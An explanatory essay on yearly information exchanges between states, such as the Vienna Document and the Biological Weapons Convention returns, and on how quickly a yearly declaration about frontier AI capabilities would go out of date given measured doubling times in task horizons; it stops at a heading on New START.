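# Annual information exchanges between states and the pace of AI progress

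## How yearly information exchanges work, and what one on AI would be for

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as sharing data or giving notice of a military exercise, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading each other. It does not limit anyone's weapons. Rival governments that are still arming against each other can agree to disclose where their brigades have their headquarters, or to keep a telephone line open for a crisis. Under some of these measures, each state fills in an agreed form about its armed forces or its biological laboratories once a year and sends it to the others. Since about 2020, researchers and some officials have asked whether similar measures could cover artificial intelligence (AI). The leading AI models change within months, so a yearly form about them might already be out of date.

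States share data with rivals because the alternative is guessing. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley hosted, starts from the fact that no state has perfect information about what its allies and adversaries can do or intend. Agreed rules make behaviour more predictable and misunderstandings rarer. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) describes two effects of disclosure. A state that discloses its forces shows that its posture is not aggressive, and others can then notice when its behaviour stops matching what it disclosed.

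In Europe, the practice grew out of the fear that a military exercise could hide the start of an attack. During the Cold War, the opposing alliances, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, regularly moved large forces for exercises. According to a 2010 article by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), states agreed in 1975 to announce exercises of 25,000 troops or more. In 1986 they strengthened the rules on notice and observation and added verification, and in 1990 they adopted the first Vienna Document, which included a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons. Notices of exercises could expose a short-term build-up, while the yearly data helped states predict how each other's capabilities would develop over the long term.

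### The Vienna Document's annual exchange

The Vienna Document is a political commitment of the OSCE's 57 participating states, which include the United States, Canada, Russia and nearly all of Europe. It is not a treaty, so no parliament has to ratify it. The latest edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), still covers the annual exchange in its first chapter. The previous edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), describes in detail how the exchange works.

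Each state first sets out its chain of command, naming every formation and unit down to brigade level, a brigade being a few thousand soldiers. For each formation and combat unit of its land forces, it then gives the peacetime location of the headquarters, the authorised number of personnel and whether the unit is active. It also counts the unit's major weapons by type: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, helicopters, vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers, artillery and a few others. States report land-based air forces in a similar way, with combat aircraft and helicopters in place of tanks. Each of these is a reporting category, a class of things or events that states must declare, with its definition and threshold. The threshold for artillery, for instance, is a calibre of 100 millimetres, so states do not report smaller guns.

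States also report their plans for deploying major weapons in the coming year. They report their defence policy and budgets separately, within three months of the budget's approval. A state with no armed forces sends a null return, a message that it has nothing to report.

States must submit their data on forces by 15 December. They have traditionally done so at a meeting, and the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes officials from all the participating states gathering in Vienna in the middle of the month. The data must be true as of the following 1 January, which is called the reference date. Because that date falls 17 days after the deadline, a state is in effect forecasting its forces. In an early example from the Swiss diplomatic archive, Dodis' *Vienna Document 1992. Annual Exchange of Military Information* (1992), Switzerland dated its tables 7 December 1992 and headed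 them as valid from 1 January 1993.

Most states file, but not all. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, reported that 50 states had supplied their data for 2023 by that February. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine supplied theirs late, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had not filed for years, and Russia was withholding its data. The head of Russia's arms control delegation said that anything Moscow sent to the OSCE would end up with Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which had cut back their own exchanges with Russia. The previous August, the Russian defence minister had argued more generally that verification without trust becomes a source of intelligence. He had an obvious interest in saying so while his army was fighting in Ukraine, but the problem is real for any exchange, because coordinates shared to reassure a neighbour in peacetime are useful to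 an enemy in war.

### The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that, without a verification regime, the parties rely on yearly returns to share information and raise confidence that everyone complies. According to *Confidence Building Measures*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the parties agreed on the idea in 1986 and the system began in 1987. It is meant to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

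The forms are lettered, but there is no Form D because the parties deleted it in 2011. The form contents below come mainly from UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*.

| Form | What the state declares |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories at the highest biosafety level: name, address, responsible organisation, funding, size in square metres, type of work and organisms |
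| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes: aims, budget, share of work that contractors do; for each main facility, floor area, staff by profession, and recent publications |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Laws and regulations on biological weapons, trade in micro-organisms and laboratory safety, and whether they have changed since last year |
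| F | Offensive and defensive research programmes since 1 January 1946 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities |

Returns for the previous calendar year are due at a small support unit in Geneva by 15 April. UNODA's *How to submit* encourages states that miss the deadline to file anyway, since a late return is much better than none. Each state chooses whether to make its return public or share it only with the other parties.

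Information gets older under the BWC calendar than under the Vienna one before it is replaced. Vienna data are current on 1 January and twelve months old when the next set takes over. A BWC return has no single reference date, but if its age is counted from the end of the year it covers, it is already three and a half months old on the day it is due and fifteen and a half months old when its successor is due. Unless the state reported it earlier, an outbreak that ended in January of the reported year may be fifteen months in the past before it appears in form B.

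### Why a year was usually enough

The yearly interval suits these forms because the things they cover change slowly. An army seldom moves a brigade's headquarters, and authorised strength changes when a ministry reorganises. A laboratory of the highest biosafety level takes years to build, and its floor area, funding source and staff size will probably change little from one April to the next.

The forms reflect this expectation. A BWC party can tick a box marked "nothing new to declare" against any measure and enter the year of its last full declaration. Under the Vienna Document, a state whose defence doctrine has not changed may refer back to what it sent before. A yearly exchange is also convenient to administer, because much else in the Vienna system runs by the year, including inspection quotas, the calendar of planned exercises, and a meeting at which states discuss how the arrangement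 is working.

Both agreements also require event-triggered notifications, which states must send within a set time of a defined event, such as an unusual outbreak or a large temporary increase in a unit's troops that was not forecast in the December data. The yearly filing therefore serves as a baseline declaration, a full statement at fixed intervals against which states report later changes. Under continuous reporting, by contrast, a state sends data or leaves them open to view all the time. The closest either exchange comes to this is a provision that lets a BWC party satisfy form B with a link to a website carrying information on outbreaks.

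The more concrete of a baseline's two uses is to give inspectors something to check. Vienna Document states must accept evaluation visits, in which officers from another state go to a declared unit and compare it with the data. The OSCE article puts the quota at one visit a year for every 60 units declared. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives a minimum of one visit and a maximum of fifteen. A state that declares 180 units in December can thus expect up to three visits the following year.

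The other use of declarations is to compare them with each other and with outside evidence. If satellite pictures show tanks at a base where a state declared none, a neighbour can use the Vienna Document's procedure to ask about them. BWC parties have no routine visits, so they rely almost entirely on comparison, such as checking this year's return against last year's, or the declared research against what the laboratory's scientists publish.

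### Carrying the idea over to AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers train it using vast amounts of data and computation, and it can then serve many purposes, from writing software to explaining nuclear physics. This breadth worries security specialists. Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in 2020 whether confidence-building measures had a role in military AI, and Horowitz and Kahn discussed the case for them again in 2021. The 2023 workshop that Shoker and colleagues recorded extended the discussion to foundation models, the wider class to which frontier models belong.

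No states exchange yearly declarations on frontier models, and the workshop did not propose that they should. It listed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, joint testing and exercises, sharing of datasets and evaluations, ways of marking AI-generated content, and system cards, in which developers publish what a model can do and how they tested it. System cards are the closest item to a declaration, but companies write them, usually for the public, and no foreign government has agreed to provide one in return.

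The latest diplomacy has focused on a hotline. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the channel and the accompanying talks as voluntary confidence-building measures that cannot be enforced or verified. Before the two leaders' next meeting, on 18 and 19 November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

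A case in the same newspaper article shows why states might want both a hotline and a baseline. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, had asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) got into sensitive infrastructure. A call would help, but the official taking it could better judge the caller's account if the caller's government had already declared which developers run such agents, what tests they perform and what controls they apply. A declaration on AI would provide that background, much as the brigade tables help a government interpret a puzzling troop movement.

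A yearly exchange would be harder to run for AI, partly because most developers of these models are companies, as Shoker and colleagues stress, so a government would be declaring things it does not own and may not know. The BWC returns offer some precedent, since form A covers private as well as public laboratories. Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. Miotto, writing about military AI, expects states to refuse measures that expose the limits of their software to adversaries, and he doubts that anyone can yet test such systems reliably enough to verify a claim about them. He also thinks states are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon to cover AI, given Russia's war. He prefers measures on the equipment that carries the software. If a drone appears at a border, the neighbours will care more about why it is there than about how well its navigation program works.

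Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful than Miotto, because information about safety can be partly separated from information about performance, and laboratories already publish some safety information. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Miotto writes about weapons and Shoker and colleagues write mostly about commercial models. For a frontier model, though, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a test of whether it can help design a weapon measures both its safety and its capability.

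The OSCE's cyber security measures are a partial precedent for software. OSCE states planned a first exchange under them for October 2014 and one every year after that. By Miotto's account, the sixteen voluntary measures range from exchanging doctrines and strategies to reporting vulnerabilities. He cites research suggesting that even unfriendly states will trade information on cyber doctrine and the organisation of their cyber forces, but still find the observation of cyber exercises too intrusive. A first AI declaration would probably be similar, mostly covering policy and institutions, which change slowly, with little on what the models can do.

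### Two ways for a declaration to go stale

The familiar problem with yearly exchanges is that declared facts go out of date. If a state declares a brigade at one base on 1 January and moves it in March, the entry is wrong until someone corrects it. Similarly, a developer may release a new AI model the week after the filing. AI also presents a subtler problem that armies rarely face. Shoker and colleagues point out that a model's abilities are not obvious once training ends, and that testers often discover new ones later. A declared list of capabilities can therefore become wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

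Stale categories are a different failure, in which every entry may be accurate and up to date but the list no longer includes what matters. The OSCE article gives an example from the rules on military activities, whose thresholds dated from the confrontation of the two blocs, when a deployment seemed significant at the size of a division or an army corps. Armies later shrank, but the thresholds stayed high. The dangerous deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to oblige anyone even to invite observers, so states could follow the rules fully and still give no warning.

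More frequent reporting fixes outdated facts but not outdated categories, which states have to rewrite, usually by consensus. States avoid some of that work in the BWC forms, which define the highest-containment laboratories according to the latest edition of the World Health Organization's biosafety manual, so the definition can change without a new negotiation.

Categories for AI would be harder to define than categories for tanks. Shoker and colleagues quote the policy researcher Helen Toner's remark that terms such as "foundation model" and "generative AI" lack "crisp boundaries". A common workaround is a compute threshold, which applies a duty to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Its main advantage is that training computation can be measured. But if a developer found a way to reach the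 same capability with a tenth of the computation, the new model would fall below the threshold, and the developer's government could leave it out and still file an accurate declaration, even if it filed every week.

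## How quickly a yearly declaration on AI goes out of date

A Vienna Document declaration is 12 months past its reference date when a new one replaces it, and a BWC return is 15.5 months past. How much that matters depends on how much the declared quantity changes in the meantime.

If a quantity doubles every D months, then at an age of *a* months it has grown by

growth factor = 2^(a/D)

Suppose a government declares a figure of 100 on 1 January and the true figure doubles every 4 months. The true figure is 200 by 1 May, 400 by 1 September and 800 by the following 1 January. It is therefore 8 times the declared figure after 12 months and about 14.7 times after 15.5 months. If it doubles every 7 months instead, it is 3.3 times the declared figure after 12 months and 4.6 times after 15.5 months.

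Officials consult a declaration throughout the year and not only on its last day, so the average factor is a fairer guide than the worst one. For a cycle of T months that starts at age zero, it is

average factor = D / (T × ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With D = 4 and T = 12, that gives 4 / 8.32 × 7, or about 3.4. On an average day the true value would be more than three times the declared one.

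| Exchange | Oldest age (months) | Factor at oldest age, D = 4 | Average factor, D = 4 | Factor at oldest age, D = 7 | Average factor, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, BWC calendar | 15.5 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Yearly, Vienna calendar | 12 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Six-monthly, no delay | 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Quarterly, no delay | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Much of the problem comes from filing delay. With D = 4, the 3.5 months that a BWC return takes to arrive multiply every later factor by 1.8. If the parties filed every six months but still 3.5 months late, the average would fall from 6.2 to 3.2. Keeping the yearly return but removing the delay would lower it almost as much, to 3.4.

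### Choosing the doubling time

The values of 4 and 7 months come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task the model can do, and that models usually finish in a fraction of the human time.

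*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the estimates for 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 6.9 or 17 in a year. A D of 4 months is close to the middle estimate, and D = 7 is a cautious choice matching the long-run trend. The fastest estimate is the least secure because it comes from the shortest stretch of data, though Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also reads the chart as showing a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024.

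METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In the January set, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

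The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own January revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, an increase of 55%, mostly because the tasks had changed. With a doubling time of four months (D = 4), that equals the gain from two and a half months of real progress. A foreign ministry comparing two yearly declarations could mistake such a revision for a leap in capability unless each entry named the test and its version.

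D may also be shrinking. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, but called that share very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the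 speed-up look larger.

Faster AI progress is worth planning for even if it is doubtful, because a shorter doubling time greatly increases yearly growth. If progress doubles in speed, the doubling time D halves and the yearly growth factor is squared, so a factor of 8 would become 64. Governments that chose a reporting interval to suit one year's doubling time could find it far too long by the next.

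### Measures with a different shape

An eightfold longer time horizon does not make a model eight times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius, so statements about how many times better a model has become depend on the measure.

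The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the best score has risen by roughly the same amount each year, about 15 points by Epoch's estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, which is D = 4 again. The same year of progress appears as an eightfold rise in the horizon but as a step from, say, 150 to 165 on the index, so a state could make its declaration look more current by reporting the index.

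Both measures lean towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential trends there, but at very different levels. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

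Naam argues that the benchmark trend misdescribes real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and around 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from Epoch's index and METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because METR times people who are new to a project and insiders are quicker, perhaps by as much as ten times. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than a METR extrapolation would predict, which definitions alone would not easily explain. If he is right, a declaration about what AI does in practice would go out of date more slowly than one about test scores.

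Two smaller pieces of evidence partly support him. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were roughly 1.8 times as fast. That is a substantial gain within one year, but the study was a pilot on a single task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

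Facts about buildings and institutions change more slowly. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the power needs of the leading AI computing systems doubled every year, so D is 12 and a declared figure would be out by a factor of 2 by the time of the next declaration. A data centre's site, owner and grid connection change less than that. The share of firms that use AI cannot pass 100%, so if a fifth of firms use it today, the share can double little more than twice.

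| Kind of fact | How it changes | State of the entry after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is best | New releases replace it | Wrong, often within weeks |
| Scores on checkable tasks | Horizon doubles every 3 to 7 months | Out by a factor of about 3 to 17 |
| Usefulness in real work | Improves, but with few comparable data | Out by an uncertain and probably smaller amount |
| Power of the largest computing systems | Doubles about yearly | Out by a factor of about 2 |
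| Share of firms using AI | Rises towards a ceiling | Somewhat low |
| Names of developers, sites and responsible authorities | Change occasionally | Mostly right |

### A declaration true on 1 January 2026

The events of 2026 are a check on these calculations. Suppose a government had used METR's published figures to declare the best models and their time horizons as of 1 January.

The declaration's leading entry would have been Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its tracker on 19 December 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Two days after the reference date, the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) used that figure as its example of what a horizon means. METR's uncertainty interval ran from under two hours to about 21 hours, so the declaration would have been imprecise.

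The declaration would also have been incomplete on its first day. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR did not add it to its results until 4 February. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives GPT-5.2's horizon as about 5.9 hours, longer than Opus 4.5's. On 29 January METR switched to its new task set, which raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 from the declared 289 minutes to 320.

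On 20 February METR published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it revised to about 12 hours in March after correcting an error in its method. On 8 May it published a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In a little over four months, the model with the longest published horizon had changed three times and that horizon had at least tripled, when a four-month doubling time (D = 4) would have predicted a doubling.

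METR stops trusting its January task set at a time horizon of 16 hours. A mid-August copy of the tracker had no entry later than May and listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 without figures. METR says one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A government that relied on published measurements would have had nothing to put in an August update, although companies were still releasing new models.

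Forecasts did not hold up any better. One group of researchers measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, which matters to safety researchers because they often monitor a model by reading what it writes. The group measures this as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes in September. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly every task in the set, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

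*November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a compilation of company announcements by the technical website TecAdmin, lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November: two from Anthropic, three from Google, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. A declaration dated 1 November would have been out of date in eight days. By the end of the month there was also no clear leader. The blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis only at its most expensive setting, and that the leading models were tied at the next setting down.

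The categories on a January form would also have gone out of date. METR's tests of judgement and Epoch's tests of office work did not yet exist in their present form, so no state could have declared a result on them. Nobody outside Anthropic had measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although METR later estimated that the acceleration began in October 2025, before the reference date. Anthropic now also sells the model behind Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology that is available only to organisations that pass a vetting programme. A form with space for only one set of safeguards per model could not have recorded that arrangement.

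The clearest sign of a danger nobody had listed came in early December. In *AI #197*, thezvi reported a joint statement by three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency, on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear when he wrote, but he took the episode as a warning that AI would gain abilities people had not thought to ask about.

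The January declaration's list of the main companies and their governments' contact points would have needed little correction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which accounted for all eight of the November releases, were already established developers when the year began. This is only one year, and possibly an unusually fast one, but the doubling times also suggest that some entries would go out of date faster than others.

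### Setting the interval by the danger

How often a fact should be reported depends on how much harm an outdated report could do, as well as on how fast the fact changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starts from the harm it is trying to prevent. Its *Safeguards Glossary* begins with the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their oxides and similar compounds, and one to three months for the same materials in spent reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, would take three to twelve months.

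The agency uses these times to set its timeliness goals, the targets for how soon it should detect a diversion. The goal is one month for weapon-usable material that has not been in a reactor, three months for weapon-usable material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The goals match these times only loosely, since a state could shape metal into bomb parts in well under a month, but they determine how often inspectors visit. Inspectors need to check a site's plutonium often, even though the stock may not change for years, because the consequences of missing a change would come quickly.

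Applied to AI, the principle would have states report an item sooner or more often the closer it is to use. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can put to work within hours or days. A training run in progress may need weeks or months to produce a model, and a data centre under construction may need a year or more before it trains anything. States would therefore report a dangerous ability in a finished model within days, large training runs monthly or quarterly, and construction plans yearly. Yearly reporting would then be adequate for some of the same items that go out of date slowly, but the reason would be their distance from use.

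The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, conversion times depend on metallurgy, which changes little from decade to decade, whereas the time between finishing a model and causing harm with it could shorten with every generation of models. Second, the IAEA's deadlines apply to inspectors who weigh and measure the material themselves. No such inspectorate exists for frontier models, so a deadline would apply to a government's own reports and rely on its honesty.

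### Reporting when something changes

A state could also report whenever the true value has moved too far from the one it last declared, rather than on fixed dates. Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson, control engineers at Lund University in Sweden, compared the two methods in papers from 1999 and 2002. They studied a sensor that reports a randomly drifting quantity to a controller, but the same arithmetic applies to reports between states.

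The error is the difference between the true value and the last reported value. Each message resets it to zero, after which it follows a random walk whose expected square grows by one unit a month. If messages go out every *h* months, the expected squared error climbs from 0 to *h* between messages and averages h/2. Under the alternative rule, the sender waits until the error reaches +d or −d. The average wait is then d² months, and the average squared error is d²/6. The two rules send the same number of messages on average when d² equals *h*, and the event-based rule then has an average squared error of h/6, one third of h/2. Its typical error in ordinary units, the square root, is about 42% lower because it sends no messages when little has happened.

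The result assumes that the quantity follows a random walk. If it grows along a smooth curve instead, the error reaches its limit at regular intervals, and event-based reporting has no advantage over a fixed schedule. AI capability as METR measures it lies between the two cases. The long trend is fairly smooth, but the best published value stays flat and then jumps when a company releases a model. Jumps favour event-based reporting even more than a random walk does, since a message after each release would keep the list of best models correct. The drawback is an irregular workload, such as eight messages in ten days in November 2026 after quieter weeks.

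The other assumptions concern the sender, and a state reporting on itself does not meet most of them. Åström and Bernhardsson's sensor observes the quantity continuously and without error, and transmits as soon as the quantity reaches the limit. A government learns about a model from the company that built it, and the company may need weeks of testing to find out what the model can do. With D = 4, a one-month delay is enough to put a message out by 19% when it arrives.

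Unlike a sensor, a government can also have a stake in what the receiver believes, and it may have reasons to read the limit narrowly or to hold a message back until a negotiation is over. Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Anthropic, for example, has made redactions for fear of helping competitors, and such reasons would remain if the reader were a foreign ministry instead of the public.

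The difference matters most when no report arrives. In the mathematical model, a receiver that hears nothing from a sensor knows that the error is still below the limit. A silent government may have nothing to report, but it may also have failed to notice a change, decided that the change did not count, or chosen to hide it, and the receiver cannot tell which. Requiring a return on a fixed date, even when there is nothing to report, removes part of this doubt. A state that sends nothing has visibly missed a deadline, and one that falsely declares "nothing to report" has made a statement that others can later disprove.

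## What states report between yearly exchanges, and how reliably

Most of the regimes that people call annual combine a yearly report with notices of changes during the year, and some deadlines in the nuclear ones are measured in days. For example, a state that submits data on its brigades in December must still notify its neighbours before a large exercise in June. The table lists the main deadlines in the texts of five agreements.

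| Agreement | Full statement | Reports in between |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Yearly, by 15 December | Large exercises: at least 42 days ahead. Answers about unusual activities: within 48 hours |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns | Yearly, by 15 April | Unusual outbreaks: promptly, with no number of days |
| New START (2011 to 2026) | Every six months, within 30 days | Changes to declared missiles, launchers and bombers: within five days |
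| IAEA safeguards agreements | After each physical stocktaking, within 30 days | Changes in nuclear material: within 30 days of the end of the month. New plants: on the decision to build |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Yearly, by 15 May | Exports of listed equipment: every quarter, within 60 days |

States have often missed these deadlines, and the reasons matter for AI. A shorter interval would help where reports failed because they came too seldom, but most of the failures on record had other causes.

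### Exercises and unusual activities under the Vienna Document

A state must notify the other participants at least 42 days before any military exercise that reaches one of four thresholds, which the Arms Control Association lists as 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. It must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. By 15 November, each state circulates a calendar of the exercises it will have to announce in the coming year, so the others hear of a routine exercise twice before it begins.

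Alerts are an exception. If commanders give the participating troops no advance warning, the state need only send its notice when the activity starts. Armies want this rule so that they can test their readiness, but it removes the warning in the case where a neighbour would most want one. On 26 February 2014, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced a surprise check of about 150,000 troops. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament building.

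Under the Vienna Document's other fast procedure, any participant worried by another's unusual and militarily significant activity can ask for an explanation, whether or not the activity reaches the thresholds. The answer is due within 48 hours. If it does not satisfy the state that asked, that state can call a meeting with the other, which any interested state may attend. Either of the two can then call a meeting of all participants.

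Many states tried to use this procedure in April 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine, again in December 2021, and repeatedly in the weeks before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Motolko Help's *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document* describes a joint request by Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia to Belarus, where Russian troops were exercising. An encyclopaedia article on the *Vienna Document* quotes Estonian officials who called the reply "insufficient". Ukraine sent its own request to Russia on 11 February. Two days later, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*, Ukraine's foreign minister announced that the 48 hours had passed without a reply.

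A shorter deadline would have gained nothing, because Ukraine knew by 13 February, eleven days before the attack, that Russia would not explain itself, and satellite pictures had shown the build-up for months. The unanswered request put a dated breach on record that other governments could cite. But it was hard to interpret as a warning, because states had gone through the same procedure in April 2021 over a build-up that ended without an invasion. A more cooperative response could also mislead. On 14 February the Ukrainian and Belarusian defence ministers agreed on transparency measures, including a visit by the Ukrainian minister to the joint exercise, but ten days later Russian columns entered Ukraine from Belarus.

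The yearly exchange failed in a different way the following winter. Under the OSCE's *Electronic Annual Exchange of Military Information* (2022), a decision of 16 November, states were to file over the organisation's communications network and could correct errors at any time by sending replacement files. In a statement attached to the decision, Ukraine said that Russia's attack made it impossible to take part in the 2023 exchange or send certain routine notices, and that it would resume when it could. It had told the other states so the day before, a month ahead of the deadline. According to Rosa Hernández, Ukraine did supply data, but late.

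Russia missed the deadline and explained afterwards. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates the refusal to 16 January, when the head of the Russian delegation wrote to the chairman of the OSCE forum that oversees the exchange. With a quarterly exchange, the other states would have had Russia's refusal by the summer of 2022, but they would have learned little from it because Russia was by then openly at war. Ukraine would have had to decide four times a year whether to publish the locations of its units.

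Earlier exchanges had more ordinary lapses. *CFE/CSBM* (2008), a cable from the U.S. Mission to the OSCE dated 23 December 2008, reports that eight days after the deadline, 44 states had submitted paper data and 45 had taken part in the electronic exchange. Four states with armed forces had sent nothing: Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan were still on the list of non-filers in 2023, so they had probably stopped treating the exchange as an obligation. Such a state would be no more likely to file every month.

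Russia filed under the Vienna Document that year, although it had suspended its part in a separate treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe and required more detailed data. But as in the year before, it left out the BRM-1K, an armoured reconnaissance vehicle that every other owner declared as an infantry fighting vehicle. The dispute was about a reporting category, so more frequent filing would only have repeated the omission.

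Declarations in that exchange were not always self-serving. The cable also records that Azerbaijan declared more tanks and artillery than the conventional forces treaty allowed, and that it exceeded both limits by more than it had a year earlier.

### New START's running database

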